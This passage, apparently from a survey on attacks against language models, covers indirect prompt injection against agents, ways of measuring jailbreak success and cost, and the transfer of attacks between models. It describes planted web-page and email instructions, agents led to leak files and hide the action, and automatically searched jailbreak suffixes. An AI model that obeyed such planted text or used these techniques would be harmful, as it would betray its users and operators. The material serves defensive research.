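where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. If TV is 0.98, for example, even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time.

The theorem has two limitations. The distributions are certain to overlap for single words, but deeper in the network, where the numbers also reflect context, Pant and colleagues only assume that they do. And an error rate above zero may still be small. The result nevertheless explains why developers cannot promise complete protection by training alone, and it shows what a design would need to fall outside the theorem. For example, separate networks could process trusted and untrusted text, or ordinary software outside the model could decide which actions to allow.

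Some researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that changes the numbers representing a word when the word appears in data rather than in an instruction. This model separated the two better than a standard one. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports that giving each source its own stream lowered the success rate of injections on nearly every benchmark. The models in that test were small, and a lower success rate still falls short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

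Even perfect separation would leave a problem, because an attacker can also supply false data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that such data can misdirect an agent that ignores every planted instruction. For example, a forged invoice with the wrong account number may be enough to make an agent that pays invoices send money to the attacker.

### Indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, the person typing the prompt was the attacker. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues examined attacks in which the user is innocent and the attack comes from something the model reads, which they named indirect prompt injection. Microsoft had just connected its Bing chatbot to web search, and companies were announcing similar products almost daily.

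Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions on a web page could influence Bing Chat when a user had the page open, even if the user couldn't see the text. They also built an example with instructions hidden in an image, for models that accept pictures. Attackers could put instructions in emails processed by an assistant, or in shared code read by a program that helps developers write code. They could even put the text on a website and wait for users to copy it into a chatbot themselves.

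A single web page with planted instructions can affect everyone whose assistant reads it. Greshake and colleagues listed what an attacker might do, including stealing private data, showing users fraudulent links that appear to come from a trusted assistant, and falsifying summaries of documents. An assistant that can read and send email could pass the instructions on to other people's assistants, much as a computer worm spreads. The researchers demonstrated several of these attacks on Bing Chat and on their own test applications, but did not measure how often the attacks would succeed.

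### From text to actions

An agent can act by itself, whereas a chatbot's harmful text does no further damage until someone reads it and acts on it. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted an instruction on a web page that got a computer-operating agent to download and run a file. Willison described the attack as about the simplest that could work. Ye and colleagues cite later research in which an email invitation let attackers locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

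David C advises assuming that an attacker who controls what a model reads can do anything the model's tools allow. The same hidden sentence might spoil a summary in one application and trigger a payment in another, so an operator cannot judge the danger from the text alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that injections are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

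Refusal training may also work less well for agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to carry out harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. Wei and colleagues' second explanation would predict this if most examples of refusal in training came from conversations.

An attack's success is easier to judge when it depends on an agent's actions, because a file has either left the computer or not, whereas people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful or useful. Ye and colleagues tested an agent that was summarising a web page, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. Ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Injections that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded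 56% to 70% of the time. A low success rate for familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a new one.

### Who attacks, who is harmed and who can fix it

The typical jailbreak and the typical indirect injection involve different people. A user who attacks a company's own assistant fits neither pattern exactly.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect injection | User against a company's assistant |
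|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who wrote what the model reads | The user |
| Usual victim | Third parties, and the developer's reputation | The user | The company |
| Who can do most about it | The model's developer | Whoever decides what the application may read and do | The company |

Experts disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. The security firm Pillar Security notes that two widely used catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language models and MITRE ATLAS, treat it as one. Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he used to think so too but changed his mind after an argument online. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else, a test reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*.

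By that test, a user who attacks a company's assistant, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, is injecting a prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes another case, in which the Stanford student Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. The instructions were confidential, but they weren't the sort of dangerous information that a developer trains every copy of a model to withhold.

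An earlier attack may have been both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. In September 2022, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot that was supposed to promote remote work. Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022) reports that they got it to accept blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and to threaten other users. The false confession embarrassed the bot's owner, but a model's developer would have little reason to forbid it, since the same sentence would be harmless in a comic story. But a developer might well train a model to refuse to make threats. If GPT-3 had been trained that way, the users who obtained the threats had jailbroken it by injecting a prompt.

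The distinction matters most when someone has to fix the problem. A developer can train a model to refuse to write threats, on behalf of every company that uses it, but cannot know which discounts a particular shop allows or which facts it wants to keep secret. The shop can write these rules into the assistant's instructions, but a customer's message may override them. The shop would do better to leave secrets out of the instructions and have ordinary software check every discount.

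## How the strength of an attack is measured

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. But they count attempts in different ways, and a single competition in 2025 produced rates of 3.4%, 12.7% and 100%.

### Attempts, goals and repetition

The rate per attempt is the number of successes divided by the number of inputs the attacker sent. An operator might use it to estimate how many hostile messages will get through tomorrow. The rate per goal is the share of the attacker's goals, such as a particular forbidden answer or an unauthorised payment, that were reached in at least one attempt. This rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, but it means little without the number of attempts. Researchers therefore often give the rate after $k$ attempts, which is the share of goals reached within the first $k$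 attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on the earlier ones. Then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about half the time with ten tries, which by the same calculation would correspond to about 7% per attempt.

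The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom quite true. Some goals are harder than others. In an extreme case, an attack might succeed every time on 3% of goals and never on the rest. The success rate would then be 3% after one attempt and still 3% after ten, although the formula gives 26% for ten. Any variation in difficulty between goals makes the formula's answer too high. But attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, in which case the answer is too low.

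### The 2025 agent competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results and is the source of the figures here and in the next few paragraphs, except where another is named. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models, without knowing which model they faced. In each of 44 scenarios with simulated tools, the attacker tried to make the agent break a stated rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The participants shared $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded.

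About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers reported an average of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a third figure, one violation for every 25 chats. The rate per goal was 100%, since attackers eventually succeeded against every model in every scenario. Rates also differed widely by method, with indirect injections succeeding in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

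At a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, the formula predicts about a 30% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed. But when the organisers tested a set of attacks from the competition, most models broke the rules in nearly 100% of the scenarios within ten queries.

The organisers had selected those attacks from the successful ones, removing any that failed a stricter automatic check and keeping up to five for each combination of scenario and model. This left 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single query was enough in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. If $p$ is 20%, the formula gives 89% after ten tries, and if it is 60%, more than 99.9%. So most of the gap comes from the choice of $p$. The 3.4% includes the failed attempts made while searching for attacks that worked, which the selected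 set leaves out.

The two rates apply to different attackers. Someone who has to invent an attack roughly resembles the competitors, while someone who has obtained a stock of proven attacks is closer to the second test. Neither rate predicts how often ordinary criminals would succeed. The prizes rewarded the number of successes, so participants had a reason to reuse whatever worked, which probably raised the rate per attempt. Beginners and people trying odd ideas would have lowered it.

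A larger contest took place from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. This is lower than in 2025, but the attackers and models were different, so it is not good evidence that models have become safer. The rate varied from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At those rates, ten independent attempts would have a 3% and 70% chance, respectively, of at least one success.

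Success also varied among participants. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. So either most participants gave up early or some were much better than others, and probably both. The contest also counted each message as an attempt, so a jailbreak that needs five messages would score at most 20%, even if it worked every time.

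### Deciding what counts as a success

Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded. In the 2025 competition, AI systems gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. The appeals probably corrected mainly wrongful rejections, because nobody had much reason to appeal against an undeserved success. The stricter check on the selected attacks may have removed some undeserved successes.

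The success rate can depend as much on how success is defined as on the attack. In another competition, on indirect injections, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. An attack that made the agent leak a file therefore failed if the agent mentioned the leak in its reply. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts, or about 3.2%, succeeded. This is close to the 3.4% rate in the earlier competition, but the two rates measure different things.

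*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm is inherently harder to score than a wrong label. Anyone can check whether a classifier labelled a picture of a panda correctly, but a language model has no single task with a correct answer. Its developer wants it not to produce harmful text, and two careful people may disagree about whether a particular reply is harmful. Non-experts may be unable to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Some attacks also count as successes even though the model only repeats a harmful passage the attacker already had.

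People read slowly, so researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are less accurate than people, and that many count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool both the target and the judge, so that a strong attack looks like a failure. A defence may also miss the same harmful replies as the judge. In the extreme case, a developer filters a model's replies with the same judge that will later score them. The model then gets a perfect score, even though any harmful reply the judge misses still reaches the user.

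Rando and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial examples because a defender has to prevent only certain behaviour, whereas an image classifier has to be right about everything. That may make a defence easier to build, but it doesn't make the result easier to score. They also accept that demonstrating an attack can be worthwhile without a precise measure of harm, provided the harm is clear and immediate, as it is in many attacks on agents.

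A success rate also has to be compared with results without an attack, as Shen and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 showed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, makes this comparison in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark by grading each system with and without attacks. None of the 39 systems in version 0.5 did better under attack.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A success rate does not measure the effort needed to find the attack. To measure that effort, Lowd and Meek counted a spammer's test messages, and the UK AI Security Institute times its experts. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that they needed between ten minutes and seven hours. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates the effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes its first results, published in July 2026, and a technical report describes the methods.

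For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote software that combines known jailbreak techniques. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests and ran only the promising combinations on the full set. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This rate per goal applies to a single attack, so it is much harder to achieve than the competition's 100%, which allowed a different attack for each goal.

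The models refused nearly all of these requests when asked without a jailbreak. Even with ten tries at each request, Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. The jailbreaks therefore caused almost all the compliance that followed.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Average cost of finding one | Estimated cost of finding the first |
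|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $393 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are averages from the random search, obtained by dividing the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues note two problems with such averages. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick reveal less weakness than ten different tricks. They therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The last column of the table gives this estimate for the median domain. Roughly,

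$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per query} \times \text{queries per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}.$$

Suppose a query costs one cent, testing a combination takes 30 queries on average, and one combination in 50 is universal. The attacker would expect to try 50 combinations and spend $15. If the successful combinations are near-duplicates, the estimate goes up, because the attacker is looking for one weakness rather than several.

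There were no successes against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from which to calculate a cost, so Timm and colleagues gave a lower bound, using the same reasoning as the formula for repeated attempts. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time. This gives 95% confidence that universal jailbreaks are rarer than that, and even at that rate, finding one would cost about $14,200. The true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreaks of this kind to find. The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. A longer search that found nothing would have raised the bound without making the models any safer.

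FAR.AI describes the difference between models as more than a hundredfold. The lower bound is about 245 times Grok's $58, but the two figures were calculated differently. Using the estimates in the last column, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok and at least 36-fold for Gemini. The dollar amounts also depend on the method the attacker is assumed to use. Someone who ran every combination on a large sample, without a quick check first, would pay about $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

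### How errors in judging affect the results

The leaderboard's judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model. It scored each reply for compliance, relevance and how much of the harmful information the reply contained, and a reply had to pass on all three. To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand. When two of them labelled the same reply, they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

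The judge's verdicts differed from the human labels on 84 replies. Reviewers reread those replies without seeing either verdict and overturned the human label in 18 cases. Measured against the corrected labels, the judge counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. Both rates may be slightly too low, because the reviewers did not reread the replies on which the judge and the labeller agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them.

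Because the judge misses some successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach the 75% threshold, if the errors were spread evenly. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted universal jailbreaks. They argue that this does not affect the comparison between models, because the judge's error rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. The check provides little evidence about how often the judge misses successes against Claude and GPT, because the 200 replies sampled from earlier versions of those models included no real successes.

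Biology is the most doubtful case. The random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models, and filters probably explain this better than the judge's errors do. The filters blocked more than 80% of the plain biological requests to each model before it could answer, but almost none of the requests to Gemini in the other domains. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so if its errors were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. The errors can't have been quite that even, however, since FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

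### What a high price leaves out

FAR.AI writes that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which can be more powerful than fixed combinations but are often more complex and expensive. Skill also made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%.

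Other omissions make the prices too low for some attackers. The estimates cover the cost of queries for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the work of writing it or of opening new accounts when a developer bans the old ones. Timm and colleagues also did not test whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

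The definition of a universal jailbreak excludes some attacks that matter, because an attacker who wants only one thing doesn't need a method that works on 75% of requests. Anthropic described the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as narrow and non-universal. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the problem had been addressed by the time the model returned on 1 July, about two weeks before FAR.AI's test. A jailbreak of that kind would not have counted on the leaderboard even if it had still worked.

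The leaderboard's four models are also no longer the newest. Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards of more recent models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. At least one of ten independent attempts on chemical weapons would succeed 13% of the time against the first model and 44% of the time against the second. These rates cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices. Attackers could succeed in 3% of attempts on a model that has no universal jailbreak, if the successes were scattered over many different attacks.

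### Severity, usefulness and comparison

Success rates and prices don't show how much damage a jailbreak could do. When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5, it published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, proposed its own scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. The scale is modelled on CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. A narrow jailbreak could rank above a universal one on such a scale if it gave the attacker more dangerous capabilities.

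A developer can also get an excellent score by making a model useless. Rando and colleagues observe that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by most measures of attack success. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index designed to account for this problem. The index combines four public tests with a new one for jailbreaks, and models earn credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

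Customers who want to compare models often have only the developers' own figures. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that they test prompt injection in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark from the 2025 competition and in 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI used an internal test for GPT-5.5. If one company reports a lower rate of successful attacks than the other, it may have used an easier test.

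## Transferability: when an attack on one model works on another

Someone who practises on a surrogate needs the resulting attack to work on the real target too. The usual measure of this is the transfer rate from one model, A, to another, B. Let $S_A$ be the set of attacks that someone has developed on A and that succeed there. The transfer rate is then

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{\text{number of attacks in } S_A \text{ that also succeed on B}}{\text{number of attacks in } S_A}.$$

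The transfer rate between two models can be very different in each direction. Suppose researchers develop 100 successful attacks on model A and another 100 on model B. If 60 of the attacks on A also work on B, but only 10 of the attacks on B work on A, the transfer rate is 60% from A to B and 10% from B to A. This could happen if A is harder to attack. Attacks that work on A would then usually work on B, whereas many attacks on B would rely on weaknesses that A doesn't have.

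An attack transfers if it works on other models, and it is universal if it works on many different requests or images. A universal jailbreak for one model may fail on every other, while a jailbreak that gets a single forbidden answer out of ten different models transfers well but isn't universal. Some attacks have both properties. Each of the patterns described in *Universal adversarial perturbations* fooled a network on most images, and the patterns also worked well on other networks.

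The terminology in the literature can be confusing. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) uses "transfer" for both properties. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) is mainly about whether jailbreaks work on other models, which is transfer in the sense used here.

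### Surrogate attacks on commercial services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether an attacker could fool a commercially hosted model while seeing only the labels it returned. Their target was a neural network that classified handwritten digits, hosted by the online service MetaMind. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, generated variations of them, and trained a surrogate model on MetaMind's labels for about 6,400 images.

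The surrogate correctly classified 67% of a standard set of test digits, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. Even so, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial digits that the researchers made with the surrogate. That figure rose to 84.24% when they started from 150 digits in the standard collection instead of their own drawings.

For its attacks to transfer, a surrogate apparently only has to misclassify the same inputs as the target. In a second test, on traffic signs, the least accurate of three surrogates produced attacks that transferred about as well as the others' or better. The test also shows that success on a surrogate is a poor guide to success on the target, since about 99% or more of the altered signs fooled the surrogates but only 64% to 69% fooled the target.

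In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using only 800 queries to each. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

These rates are less alarming than they seem. The researchers had uploaded the training digits themselves and had each service train a model on them, so they were not attacking a product that either company had built for its customers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes this distinction, contrasting the Google service with Cloud Vision, an image-recognition product that Google trains on its own data. The attackers also knew the task and began with 100 digits from the same collection. Amazon's service turned out to use logistic regression, a simple method based on weighted sums,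 and so did the surrogate behind the 96.19% figure. A neural-network surrogate trained with the same 800 queries reached 87.44%. The researchers also changed pixels by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which leaves a digit legible but would be obvious in most photographs.

The experiments show that an operator can keep a model's type, parameters and training data secret and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can send the model a few hundred queries.

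*Transferability in Machine Learning* also compares different kinds of model trained on the same digits. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the images made to fool a logistic regression model. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on the kind of model the images were made to fool. Some of this variation arises because the attack on decision trees changed the images much less than the other attacks did, so those images were less likely to fool other models. Having five different models vote on each digit was only a partial remedy, as the majority was still wrong on 44.14% of the images made against logistic regression.

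Attacks also transfer more easily when the attacker wants any error rather than a specific one. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a study of large image models in which altered pictures often caused errors in other models but rarely made them choose the label the attacker wanted. This difference gives little protection to spam filters and malware detectors, because they have only two possible labels and any error on a malicious input is the one the attacker wants.

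### From open models to commercial chatbots

Seven years later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that jailbreaks transfer too. The researchers used white-box access to two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to search automatically for text that made the models comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They then tried these suffixes with 388 harmful requests on commercial chatbots, whose internals they could not see. The table gives the percentage of requests each chatbot complied with.

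| Target | No attack | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column gives a rate per goal, so it is higher than the rate for a single suffix. Google's PaLM 2 also had more chances to fail, because the researchers took eight answers from it each time and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

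Zou and colleagues believed they were the first to show that automatically generated universal jailbreaks transfer reliably across a wide range of language models. The result surprised them partly because some of the target models divide text into tokens differently from the models used in the search. It was also worrying for developers who kept their models' parameters secret, since an attacker could run the whole search on a freely available model. The researchers told the companies before publishing and expected the specific suffixes in the paper to stop working soon.

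The differences between models matter as much as the high rates. GPT-3.5 complied with most requests and Claude 2 with almost none. Newer models may have had better safety training, which would also explain why GPT-4 resisted the attacks better than GPT-3.5. But Zou and colleagues warned against drawing firm conclusions from these differences, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This made Vicuna in effect a rough copy of GPT-3.5, so attacks on it might be expected to work on GPT-3.5 in particular. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

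### Later tests found less transfer

Meade and colleagues examined transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Their finding, like the table's row for Claude 2, is a reason to doubt the common belief that a jailbreak developed by this method on one model will generally work on others. It doesn't show that the rates in the table are wrong, because the study used different target models.

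Attacks that use images transferred even less well. Many language models now accept images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request that accompanies it. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* reports even partial transfer in only two situations. In one, the models had the same pretraining and starting parameters but differed slightly in the data used for later training. In the other, the "two models" were the same model saved at different points during training. By contrast, attacks commonly transfer between image classifiers.

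An attack can fit its source model too closely. As the search by Zou and colleagues went on, the suffixes fit the open models increasingly well, but their success on the commercial models rose and then began to fall, presumably because the search had started to exploit peculiarities of the open models. Something similar might explain the failures with images, since an attacker can adjust an image in far more ways than a short piece of text.

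Lenient judging may explain some of the disagreement. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that weaker automatic judges, which count many harmless answers as successes, tend to overestimate transfer.

### Why attacks carry over

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues, that adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns people can't see, would also explain transfer, because models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. *Transferability in Machine Learning* tested transfer between models of the same kind by training five of each kind on separate batches of 10,000 digits, with no images in common. At least 49% of the adversarial images made for one neural network still fooled another, and for logistic regression the figure was over 94%. All the digits came from one collection, so models trained on different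 batches could still learn the same patterns.

Shared data can't be the only cause, because fewer attacks transferred from decision trees trained on the same batches. The theory is also hard to test on commercial language models, because their developers seldom disclose their training data. And it doesn't obviously explain why attacks would transfer better in one direction than the other.

Angell and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They took 20 open models from three families and tried 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests, sampling ten answers each time. They then measured how similarly each pair of models represented ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they recorded which 100 other prompts a model placed closest to it in its internal activity. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in models A and B, the similarity is

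$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|},$$

or the number of neighbouring pairs that the models have in common, divided by the number that occur in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, for example, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Since all the prompts were harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse requests.

A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average score the model's answers to it received for being helpful and harmful. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Strength was also a good predictor for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

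This result is about predicting transfer and doesn't give a transfer rate. Jailbreaks' strength on model A might correctly rank their chances of working on model B even if few of them worked on B. Similar models also tend to come from the same family and share training data, so the correlation alone cannot show whether transfer depends on the similarity itself or on this shared background.

An experiment in the same paper comes closer to doing so, and it also tests the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers, using three pairs of models from different families. They used only answers to harmless requests, so the imitator learned nothing about how its teacher responded to jailbreaks. In all three pairs, the models' internal representations became more alike, with similarity rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and jailbreaks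 that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the teacher. This is good evidence that training a model on another's outputs can itself cause attacks to transfer, although the experiment involved only open models, which lacked a commercial chatbot's filters.

Wei and colleagues gave two explanations for jailbreaks, one of which is that refusal training fails to generalize. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in the models' representations, and not just this failure to generalize. Their experiments don't settle this. If two models represent text in the same way, refusal training may well leave the same gaps in both, and attacks would transfer for that reason.

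Ball and colleagues give a more specific account of what makes an attack strong. Earlier research had found that several open models have a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Activity further along this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Ball and colleagues used Zou and colleagues' method to generate 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, and measured how far each suffix moved the model's activity back along the refusal direction. The suffixes that moved it furthest were the most likely to succeed on requests other than the one they were made for. Requests that produced little activity in the refusal direction without a suffix were also easier targets.

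Similarity in meaning between two requests, such as two questions about fraud, had surprisingly little effect on whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. It accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and for some models almost none. This analysis compares requests to a single model, so it is evidence about universality. When the researchers compared two models, they found the lopsided pattern in the invented example above. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama.

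### The 2026 indirect injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) provides a much larger set of results on transfer. It analyses the Gray Swan competition on indirect injections mentioned earlier, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools such as email, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one item that the agent would read, such as a message or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

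The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, and on Gemini in all 37. More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. The developer seemed to matter more. All the Claude and GPT models had low rates, and Gemini's rate was far above Kimi K2's, although the two models scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they could not have favoured one.

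To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on every model in the competition and on two other models. The table shows how often attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
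|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks usually transferred from robust models to weaker ones, but rarely the other way. Gray Swan released only 95 attacks to the public, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and worked on none of the closed models. An attacker who practises on a freely available model may therefore learn little about how to attack the strongest commercial ones. Someone who finds a way past a strong model can probably use the same attack on many others.

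The overall figures show the same thing less clearly. About 67 of the attacks (2.5%) succeeded against Opus, including at least half of the 44 that had beaten it before. Without those repeats, fewer than 2% of the attacks transferred to Opus from other models. Of all the attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for having beaten it.

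Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit fundamental weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models depend on simpler tricks. This fits the evidence that an attack's strength on the source model predicts whether it transfers. The results may also reflect participants reusing ideas that had worked on other models. Someone might develop an attack on several weak models before trying it on Opus. If it succeeded there, it would be recorded as an attack on Opus that "transferred" to models it had already beaten. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may have inflated the transfer rates. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two directions, since participants would also have tried their weak-model attacks on strong models, and those attempts mostly failed.

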